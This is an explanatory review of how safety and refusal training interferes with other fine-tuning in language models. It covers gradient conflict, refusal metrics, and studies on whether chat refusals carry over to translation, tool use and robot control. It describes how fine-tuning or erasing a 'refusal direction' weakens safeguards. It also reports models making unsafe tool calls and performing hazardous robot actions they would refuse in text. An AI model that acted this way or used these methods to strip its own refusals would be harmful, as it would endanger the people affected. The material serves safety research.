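# Negative transfer and interference when safety data is spread across many tasks

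## What does it mean for safety training to interfere with other training?

Negative transfer occurs when training a machine learning model on one task lowers its performance on another. The risk is constant in large language models because they use the same parameters for chat, summarization, translation, programming and the use of software tools. Those parameters must also produce refusals, in which the model declines a request because fulfilling it would cause harm. Developers teach refusal by mixing safety data, which are examples of how to respond to harmful or borderline requests, into the training data for other tasks. Safety data can make a model less useful, and ordinary task data can weaken refusal. Developers can put all the safety examples in chat or spread them across the kinds of work that people ask for, and it is not obvious whether spreading them strengthens or weakens refusal.

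### How a model learns to refuse

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers collectively written as θ. Pretraining sets the parameters using an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them further using a much smaller collection with a particular purpose.

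In supervised fine-tuning the collection consists of prompts with good answers attached. The loss is a number that measures how improbable the model finds those answers:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. A token the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token it gave probability 0.1 adds 2.3. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pretraining uses the same loss, but fine-tuning leaves out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. A supervised safety example has the same form as any other, with a harmful request as the prompt and a refusal as the answer.

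Preference training works from pairs of answers to one prompt, a chosen one and a rejected one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, the loss is

L(θ) = −log σ( β [ log π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected answers, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, builds its safety pairs from the model's own output. The model answers each harmful prompt three times, and if it has produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen one.

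Both kinds of training use the gradient of the loss, ∇L, to lower the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate.

A batch usually holds several kinds of work. The data mixture is the set of sources together with the share of each, and the shares can be very uneven. In the supervised mixture for a family of Portuguese models, described in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), general instruction following takes up 80.1% of some 874 million tokens. Function calling, which is a form of tool use, has 2.0%, translation 0.7%, coding 0.3% and summarization 0.03%. These shares matter because, averaged over many random batches, the gradient of a mixture is the sum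 of the sources' gradients, each weighted by its share. (Whether examples or tokens make up the share depends on how the training code averages the loss. Refusals tend to be short, so the two counts can differ a good deal.)

### Measuring refusal

Two error rates describe how well a model refuses. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. Despite the word "attack", the prompts need not contain any trick. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, often because they resemble harmful ones. Lambert gives an example from 2023, when a user asked a chatbot how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning stop a running program, and received a lecture on harming living beings. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures over-refusal by averaging the model's refusal rates on two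 benchmarks, using 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 safe prompts from XSTest, and counts both direct and indirect refusals.

Neither the attack success rate (ASR) nor the rate of refusing harmless requests means much alone, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two measures from signal detection theory instead. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert a share into units of the normal distribution. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well refusals separate the two sets, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures the threshold for refusing, with a lower c for a model that refuses more. Suppose a new safety mixture moves H from 90% to 97% and F from 10% to 25%. The ASR drops from 10% to 3%, but d′ stays at about 2.56 while c falls from 0 to −0.60,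 which means the model refuses more requests of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

Studies also differ in how they classify refusals. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, counts an attack as successful whenever WildGuard, an automatic classifier, does not label the response a refusal, so a garbled answer counts as a success. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) labels repetitive and unclear responses separately, so its rates of refusal and harmful compliance need not add up to one. This difference matters when fine-tuning has damaged a model enough to make it ramble.

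Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested how much the choice of evaluator and cutoff changes the measured attack success rate (ASR). They used eight common evaluators to score 1,040 responses from two Llama models under one attack. One author's hand labels put the ASR at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker. Changing the cutoff on a single five-point judge lowered the ASR from 4.6% to 1.3%. When two data mixtures differ by two or three points at rates this low, the gap may reflect the evaluator more than the data.

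Commercial systems add a further complication, because a filter outside the model may do the refusing. On a hard over-refusal benchmark, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of harmless prompts to Anthropic's Opus 5, while the model itself wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. Only the 6.2% can be evidence of how the model's training mixture shaped its refusals.

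### Three directions of interference

Writers use "interference" and "trade-off" for at least three effects, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Safety data can make a model less helpful. Researchers call the loss of general capability the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score after. Over-refusal is a separate problem. A model can keep all its knowledge of chemistry and still refuse to answer a student's homework question, and a multiple-choice test would not show this.

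Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless task data, such as a company's own arithmetic problems, can make it answer requests it used to decline. The relevant measurement is the attack success rate (ASR) before and after task training. *DataRx* (2026) found such losses after fine-tuning on specific tasks, and they were substantially larger when the learning rate was ten times higher. The higher rate also tended to give better task accuracy, so a developer has a reason to choose it.

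Safety data for one task type can change refusal in another. A task type is the kind of work requested, regardless of subject. For example, a request about explosives can be a question, a document to translate or a program to complete. Safety examples in chat might improve refusal in translation, worsen it or have no effect. Testing this requires varying the safety data in one task type and measuring refusal in a different one, because an average ASR over all tasks doesn't show the effect on each task.

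This last effect can also take the form of over-refusal, if a model ties refusal to a request's form rather than its content. To reduce this risk, *How I Aligned Your Model* added harmless short requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain", because its safety data paired requests in that form almost entirely with refusals.

Transfer therefore has a sign and a direction. Training on A may help or hurt B, and training on B may affect A differently. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, measured both effects for pairs of ordinary task types, none of them concerned with safety. In a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions by 5.3 percentage points, while adding those questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Similarly, finding that safety data reduces helpfulness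 only a little does not show how much the helpfulness data reduces refusal.

### The first-order rule

A short calculation connects these effects to the gradients. Suppose a training step moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of whatever the batch contained. Let L be the loss on some task of interest, which may or may not have been in the batch. For a small step, a Taylor expansion gives

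L(θ − ηg) = L(θ) − η⟨∇L(θ), g⟩ + terms of order η²

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Ignoring the small terms, **the step changes L by about −η⟨∇L, g⟩**. L falls if the inner product is positive, which means the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. L rises if the inner product is negative, and is unchanged to first order if it is zero.

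The rule predates the safety literature. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer and interference between two examples by the inner product of their gradients. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the same quantity from how the loss on one example changes with the size of a step taken on another. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the rule to the gradients for a user's task and for safety. The two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, and the method then projects the conflicting component out of the task gradient.

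Under the inner-product rule, a small step on A should change B's loss by exactly as much as an equal step on B changes A's, because an inner product is the same in either order. Measured transfer is not symmetric in this way, but that does not contradict the rule, which describes how one small gradient step affects loss. Experimenters score accuracy or refusal instead of loss, and a training run takes thousands of steps, during which the gradients change direction. Popular optimizers also rescale the step separately for each parameter, so the model does not move straight down the gradient. Even for one step, the part of the change that the rule neglects grows with the square of the step's size, as *ASCENT* (2026) notes for its own estimates of safety change.

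### Two gradients, worked through

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (1, 0), a safety gradient of (−0.6, 0.8) and a learning rate of 0.1. Both gradients have length 1, and their inner product is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6, so they conflict fairly strongly.

A step along the plain sum of the two gradients, (0.4, 0.8), changes the helpfulness loss by −0.1 × (1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.8) = −0.04. It changes the safety loss by −0.1 × (−0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8), which is also −0.04. Both objectives improve despite the conflict, because each gradient lowers its own loss by more than the other gradient raises it.

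With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, as in a mixture with one safety example in ten, the step becomes (0.84, 0.08). The helpfulness loss falls by 0.084, but the safety loss changes by −0.1 × (−0.504 + 0.064) = +0.044, so it rises even though the batch contains safety data.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Change in helpfulness loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
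| 1 | 1 | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | −0.040 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.084 | +0.044 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.100 | +0.060 |

The break-even point in the example is a safety weight of 37.5%. For two gradients of length 1 whose inner product is −k, the safety loss falls only if the safety weight exceeds k/(1 + k), so with a mild conflict of k = 0.1, a weight of just over 9% is enough. If the safety gradient in the example were half as long, as might happen once a model already refuses most of its training prompts, the break-even weight would rise to about 55%.

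So conflict alone need not cause harm, and a small share of safety data can fail to prevent harm. This arithmetic explains one form of dilution, in which refusal weakens because safety examples make up too little of the training. A separate problem is having too few safety examples for each task type. The numbers here are invented, and how often and how strongly real safety and helpfulness gradients conflict has to be measured.

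### Conflict and forgetting

The last row of the table, with no weight on safety, shows forgetting, unlike the other rows. In joint training, the gradient of the safety loss usually grows as that loss rises, until the weighted gradients cancel and the model settles on a compromise, which may be a poor one. Without safety data, no safety gradient counteracts the decline in refusal, which can continue for as long as training does.

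Researchers have tended to study interference in joint training and in sequential training separately. In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined joint training on 15 tasks and found that most of the neurons and parameters active for one task were also active for others, so the tasks' gradients could conflict in many places. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) studies sequential training, in which a provider first trains a model for safety and a customer then fine-tunes it on, for instance, sentiment analysis or Python code. Sun and colleagues consider the reverse order, where safety training comes last and the model may forget general abilities. In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that "negative transfer" in sequential learning covers both losing old skills and having old knowledge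 hinder new ones, so the term alone doesn't show which a paper has measured.

A model can forget its safety training even without gradient conflict. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compared fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples with fine-tuning on the 100 whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In one setting, choosing the low-conflict examples lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 83.0% to 54.2%, but the ASR stayed above 52% in every setting. Conflict made the damage worse, but general parameter drift caused much of it.

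If safety training has brought the safety loss to its minimum, the gradient of that loss is zero, a fact *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses in its proofs. Its inner product with any task gradient is then also zero, so the first-order rule predicts no harm from any direction. The remaining second-order term grows with the square of the distance the weights move and depends on how sharply the loss curves. A developer who checked only the angle between gradients at the start of fine-tuning would see no warning. Lambert describes a related result by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that the decline in earlier skills tracked how far a model's output probabilities had moved from those of the original (R² = 0.96).

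The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing some of the earlier data into later training. The model then trains on both kinds of data together, so developers must again decide how much of each to include. Replay does not always work. When *DataRx* mixed randomly chosen safety examples into task training, some datasets improved safety a great deal for certain models and tasks, while others did little or made safety worse.

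### Adding safety data and redistributing it

"More safety data in more tasks" can describe several different experiments. Suppose a developer has a mixture of 10,000 examples, including 1,000 safety examples that are all in chat, and wants to cover four more task types.

| Design | Safety examples in chat | Safety examples in each of four other task types | Ordinary examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
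| Starting mixture | 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Add safety examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 36% |
| Replace ordinary examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Redistribute safety examples | 200 | 200 | 9,000 | 10% |

If refusal in coding improves after the developer adds safety examples, the cause may be the variety, the fivefold rise in safety data, or the 40% increase in total training data. Replacing ordinary examples with safety examples keeps the total at 10,000, which makes it a fixed-budget comparison. But if the model then gets worse at summarization, the cause might be conflict with the safety data or the loss of 4,000 ordinary examples. Only redistributing the existing safety examples holds both the total and the safety share constant, so it comes closest to testing whether spreading helps. However, it cuts chat's safety examples from 1,000 to 200, so refusal could improve in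 the other four task types and weaken in chat, a decline that the average would hide.

Published experiments have these ambiguities. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares three fine-tuning mixtures of 10,000 examples each: half safety and half general, all safety, and all general. Going from the first to the second doubles the safety data and also removes every general example. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to stress-test safety learned at an earlier stage, but it would be a misleading measure of what 5,000 extra safety examples do. Siboni and Rostami acknowledge a similar limit in their design, which splits 6,000 examples equally among the sources in each mixture. A mixture with fewer sources has more examples from each, so the choice of sources and the number of examples per source change together. Separating their effects would require runs that hold the number of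 examples per source fixed, which the study did not include.

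## Does refusal learned in chat carry over to other tasks?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that refusal learned in chat does carry over to other tasks, but that much of it can be lost, and the loss varies greatly from model to model. If refusal were a single general skill, a developer could teach it in chat and expect it to appear in translation, coding and tool use, so spreading safety data over many task types would not be worthwhile. Every task type would need its own safety examples if the model instead learned refusal as a separate habit for each task.

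Most of these experiments concern tool use, where the model writes a structured command and other software executes it. A command to place a trade or change a student's grade can do harm even if the model's text is polite and cautious. Tool use and robot control differ from chat more than summarization or translation does, so losses of this size may not occur between ordinary text tasks.

### The same request with and without tools

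In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models harmful requests from six regulated fields. Models that refused in text still attempted forbidden tool calls, and did so 219 times even when the system prompt stressed safety. Rewording the system prompt changed the gap between text and tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

A count of such cases partly reflects how often a model refuses in chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, remove this effect by looking only at requests that the model refused in chat. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched triples. One version of each request is plain chat, another gives the model tools, and the last adds pressure to comply. The prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmless. Short programs check each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting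 protected data or skipping an authorization, so nobody has to judge whether a call was harmful. These checks wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

Each of the five models received 384 harmful triples. The table shows the results without added pressure. Its last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refusal rate in chat | Unsafe tool calls if the model refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls if it did not refuse in chat |
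|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The models made unsafe tool calls on between 10% and 52% of the requests they refused in chat. But all five made unsafe calls less often on those requests than on ones they didn't refuse. Whatever leads a model to refuse in chat therefore seems to have some influence on its tool calls, although the requests it refuses may simply be more blatant.

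A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor predictor of its safety with tools. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal was more than twice as high. Pressure clearly raised the rate in only two models, so it was not the main cause. A safety reminder in the system prompt lowered the rate in every model. Compared with a neutral system prompt, it cut the rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

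Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so the 11% figure may partly reflect infrequent tool use rather than an ability to recognize harm.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their design. The prompts with tools name specific tools and the chat prompts do not, so the wording changes along with the tools. They also did not control how the models learned to refuse, so a gap between chat and tool use could mean that the safety data covered only chat, or that later training in tool use weakened a refusal that had once been general.

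### Training on text refusals alone

A more direct test is to add safety data in chat and measure how tool use changes. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did this in *Before Retrieval Begins* with seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page from a given address. A harmful prompt asked the model to use the page for one of 296 harmful purposes, and a harmless prompt asked for a summary of the same page.

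Before any extra training, the models fetched the page for between 8% and 90% of the harmful requests and at least 95% of the harmless ones. Fetching a page does no harm in itself, but a harmful answer followed in 74.5% of cases on average. In 33.6% of the fetches for harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

Nawal and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with short text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the harmful training requests appeared in the test, and the training data contained no tool definitions, tool calls or tool output. The share of harmful requests for which the model fetched the page fell by 19.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 points in Hermes-3 and 61.5 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B. These three models still fetched the page for 95% to 99% of harmless requests.

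The other four results are inconclusive because a fall in harmful calls is weak evidence of refusal if the model can no longer use the tool properly. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls also fell, to 80.7%. Qwen2.5-7B began producing repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests.

A small set of text refusals can change behavior in a task type that the safety data never covered, at least in some models. The size of the effect is less certain because the study used one recipe and one random seed per model. Training on the 80 harmless examples alone would help show how much of the fall came from the refusals and how much from fine-tuning on text without tools. The training and test requests also came from the same benchmark, HarmBench, so the models had to carry refusal over to a new form of output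 but were tested on a familiar kind of request.

### Robot control

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change of task in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. They gave seven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, five hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in a pot of water. They changed the interface while keeping the model and instruction the same.

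| Interface | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| User asks for instructions in text | 73% |
| Simulated robot, model writes code | 25% |
| Simulated robot, model sets gripper positions | 19% |
| Physical robot, model sets gripper positions (six models, 612 trials) | 18% |
| Physical robot, model sets joint angles (three models, 252 trials) | 41% |

The contrast was starkest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned down all of the text requests but never declined a task on the physical robot.

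Text prompts name the objects, while a robot controller has to recognize them from camera images. This difference doesn't seem to explain the gap in refusal, because refusal stayed at 18% when the simulated robot's prompt included a list of the objects. In text, models that were given the same list and told they were robot controllers refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples and the power bank task in 68 of 70. When they had the list and controlled the simulated robot, they never refused either task.

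In the transcripts, the models often didn't consider the danger. No model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of the 174 runs where it went along with the burner task, although the same models bring up these hazards in text. Refusal may have failed to transfer here because the models skipped the reasoning that normally precedes it. More refusal examples might not fix this unless they also taught the model to consider consequences before moving.

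Changing the interface can also increase refusal. Both Claude models agreed to every text request from a user about stabbing a baby doll, but on the physical robot, the doll task had more refusals than any other. About half of the refusals before the robot moved (35 of 69) were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Each task was worded only one way, and some groups were small, so the overall fall in refusal is more reliable than the figures for particular tasks.

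### From file systems to other tools

Transfer was much more complete in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Their method, ReDiR, protects tool-using models against harmful goals that only become clear over several turns. They trained it on 55 file-system tasks and tested it on 295 tasks in eight other tool domains, including a command line, a database and shopping sites. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of harmful tasks in the eight unseen domains that the model completed. MAGE and ToolShield are earlier defenses, which Dai and colleagues set up using the same 55 tasks.

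| Model | No defense | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

ReDiR also caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks, 30 of which came from unseen domains.

There is little reason to expect the same result from ordinary fine-tuning on 55 refusals, because ReDiR leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called a safety encoder. Before every action, the encoder condenses the whole history into eight vectors and passes them to the model as extra input. To create the training targets, Dai and colleagues show the original model the harmful goal all at once and keep a safe response. They then train the encoder to make the model produce that response when the goal is spread over several turns. The loss gives extra weight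 to the opening tokens and those that determine the action, and it includes a term that keeps the model's behavior on harmless requests close to the original.

The main experiments do not include plain fine-tuning on the same 55 tasks, so they cannot show how much transfer the data alone would produce. Smaller tests on 30 harmful tasks suggest that the method's additions to plain fine-tuning matter a great deal. The full method had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. The ASR was 33.3% without the extra weight on the opening tokens, and 36.7% when a different model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote the training targets.

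The eight unseen domains are also more alike than tool use and chat are. All of them run in the same software framework, where the safe response is always the same command to end the task. ReDiR helped much less on AgentDojo, a benchmark with a different framework and a different threat: harmful instructions in a tool's output. ASR fell from 20.7% to 13.1% for Qwen, from 17.1% to 11.8% for Ministral and from 4.1% to 3.5% for Gemma. Safety learned on one set of tools can therefore extend to others, but this result doesn't show that refusal learned in chat would extend to tool use.

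### A shared refusal direction

Partial transfer would make sense if different task types shared some of the internal machinery of refusal. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference:

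r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

For each of 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed this vector, r, at many layers and token positions and kept the one with the clearest effect on refusal. Removing the activations' component along r made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the benefits of yoga. All of these requests were made in chat.

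If every task type relies on this direction, safety training in chat should have some effect on a task type that the safety data never covered. The size of the effect would depend on how strongly a harmful request in the new format activates the direction, and on whether that activation can still influence the output. Refusal should weaken gradually as the format becomes less like chat.

Changing the answer format is enough to weaken the refusal signal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared open and multiple-choice versions of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions it usually refused in open form. For those questions, the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are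 at right angles) was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open version and about 0.036 in the multiple-choice version, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The evidence from a second model, Qwen3-8B, was much weaker.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar drop when models used tools. Activation along the refusal direction fell in four of their five models, and lower activation predicted unsafe calls in all five. In 76% to 86% of random pairs of one safe and one unsafe run, the unsafe run had the lower activation. But restoring the activation to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models, though it prevented 90% in Gemma. It mostly worked by stopping the model from calling any tool, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The direction seems to have more effect on whether the model acts than on how safely it acts.

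This may not be a fair test of the theory, because the vectors might have been the wrong ones. In chat, erasing the chosen direction lowered refusal in three models but raised it in Qwen and Gemma. Only Command R's vector passed Arditi and colleagues' check that erasing the direction leaves answers to harmless prompts largely unchanged.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. They computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. They conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional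 features for particular subjects and styles. Their categories differ by reason for refusing rather than by type of task, so it remains open whether refusals in translation and coding share a direction.

*Minionese* describes two more revisions from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, so a model can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it. Recognition might therefore transfer to a new type of task even if refusal does not.

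### Refusal tied to a task and a concept

Another account predicts much less transfer. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) treat a request as a task combined with a concept. Whether the request is safe depends on the combination: "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe.

One experiment used a toy model with about three million parameters, whose prompts contained symbols instead of words. In each prompt, two task tokens specified how to transform a string of other tokens, which represented the concept. Safety training taught the model to output a "null" token for unsafe combinations and to follow the instructions otherwise. The model had learned 12 task tokens, but two of them never appeared in safety training. Each of these two specified the same transformation as one of the other ten.

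Refusal hardly transferred to task tokens that were missing from safety training, even though the model had already learned what those tokens did. When both task tokens in an unsafe prompt had appeared in safety training, the model gave the null output with at least 99.6% accuracy. When one of the two had not, it carried out the unsafe instruction with 92% to 100% accuracy. This held for supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and unlearning, each at two learning rates.

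A small change that safety training made to the weights may explain this result. The change acted strongly on the activations of familiar unsafe prompts and barely affected those of safe prompts. Unsafe prompts with an unfamiliar task token had activations similar to those of safe prompts, so the change had little effect on them either. Jain and colleagues also found that safe and unsafe requests form separate clusters of activations in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. However, they held out tasks only in the toy model, where task tokens are arbitrary symbols. A large language model has been trained on "translate" and "summarize" in many related contexts, so it has more opportunity to connect them.

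Some evidence from larger models supports the account. Nawal and colleagues split 147 harmful requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a detail (such as "step by step"), then replaced or removed these parts in every combination. On average, the operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points, the topic by 8 and the detail by 7. Compared with a fully neutral request, the harmful topic alone lowered the rate by 1.5 points, the operation alone by 12.3 and the detail alone by 3.0, but all three together lowered it by 37.5, more than the sum of their separate effects. The rewriting also changed how natural and how specific the requests were, and an operation in this sense is narrower than a task type, but the models were clearly not reacting to dangerous topics alone.

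If refusal relies on a direction shared across tasks, it should weaken on a task type missing from the safety data, whereas under the strict task–concept account it should almost disappear. Models trained on text refusals made fewer harmful tool calls despite having no safety examples with tools, which is evidence against the strict account. The near-total absence of refusal in some robot tasks fits that account better, although a failure to reason about consequences could also explain it.

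The accounts also differ on what new safety data would do. If the core of refusal is shared across tasks, a few examples in each new task type might be enough to extend what the model learned in chat. If refusal depends on particular combinations of subject and task type, adding more harmful subjects in chat would do little for coding or tool use, and each task type would need its own harmful examples. It would also need harmless ones, or the model could learn to refuse the task itself.

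## Does spreading safety examples over many tasks strengthen or dilute refusal?

Spreading refusals over several task types strengthened refusal in the two published experiments that tested it most directly. Neither found that dividing a fixed number of examples among more tasks diluted refusal. However, both experiments date from 2024 and used models that are weak by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated either one on newer models. In one of the models, refusals of harmless requests also rose steeply. It is also unclear whether the number of tasks mattered or only which tasks were included.

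### Malicious documents in five text tasks

In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied requests in which the harm lies in the supplied document, such as a request to summarize a guide to burglary. They covered five tasks: summarization, English-to-Chinese translation, sentiment analysis, next sentence prediction, and case conversion (restoring capital letters in lower-case text).

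For the safety data, they collected 2,000 malicious documents averaging about 700 tokens and used Llama 2, with a system prompt that made it cautious, to write a refusal for each. For a single task with the instruction a, the training loss is

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ⁺) − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ⁻ | a, xᵢ⁻)

The sum on the left covers M harmless examples, each with a prompt x⁺ and a helpful answer y⁺. The sum on the right covers N malicious documents x⁻, each with a refusal y⁻. For mixed training the loss is

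L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ⁺) − Σⱼ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ⁻ | aⱼ, xᵢ⁻)

where j runs over the five task instructions and each task has B refusals. M was always 20,000, drawn from a general instruction dataset called Alpaca. The number of refusals was 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000, so they made up between 0.05% and 9% of the training data. In mixed training each task supplied 20% of the refusals, which means that a run with 500 had 100 per task. Since the totals stayed the same, this is a fixed-budget comparison in which the refusals are only redistributed.

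### Refusals in one task, tested on the other four

Before mixing tasks, Fu and colleagues measured how far refusals learned in one task carried over to the others. They trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on refusals in a single task, then tested them on 100 malicious documents in the other four. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of malicious documents that a model processed, averaged over those four tasks.

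| Task of the refusals | Llama 1, 500 refusals | Llama 1, 2,000 refusals | Llama 2, 500 refusals | Llama 2, 2,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 57.5% | 22.0% | 38.0% | 46.3% |
| Sentiment analysis | 41.8% | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.3% |
| Translation | 36.3% | 34.0% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Case conversion | 49.3% | 41.3% | 59.5% | 65.3% |
| Next sentence prediction | 34.5% | 33.5% | 62.3% | 59.0% |

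With only 10 refusals, the ASR was at least 93% whatever the training task. With 500, it fell to between 34.5% and 62.3%, so training on refusals in any one of these tasks considerably lowered the ASR on the others. This is more transfer than the toy model of Jain and colleagues would suggest, although the five tasks are closely related, since each puts a short instruction next to a long document.

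Fu and colleagues conclude that summarization is the best task to train on. For Llama 2, summarization had the best average at every count from 100 refusals upward. For Llama 1, it was best only with 2,000 refusals, and with 500 it was the worst of the five tasks. The averages also cover different tests, because each leaves out the task that the model trained on. Only summarization's average therefore excludes summarization, which earlier work by some of the same researchers had found to be the most weakly protected task.

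### The same number of refusals, spread over five tasks

The next table compares single-task with mixed training. In each pair of figures, the left is from a model trained on refusals in the tested task only, and the right is from a model trained on refusals spread over all five tasks.

| Model | Refusals | Malicious documents processed (case conversion) | Harmless news articles processed (summarization) |
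|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 100 | 99% → 99% | 99% → 98% |
| Llama 1 | 500 | 74% → 20% | 82% → 29% |
| Llama 1 | 1,000 | 72% → 28% | 22% → 9% |
| Llama 1 | 2,000 | 90% → 22% | 28% → 9% |
| Llama 2 | 100 | 90% → 72% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama 2 | 500 | 75% → 30% | 97% → 96% |
| Llama 2 | 1,000 | 81% → 52% | 98% → 97% |
| Llama 2 | 2,000 | 85% → 58% | 98% → 97% |

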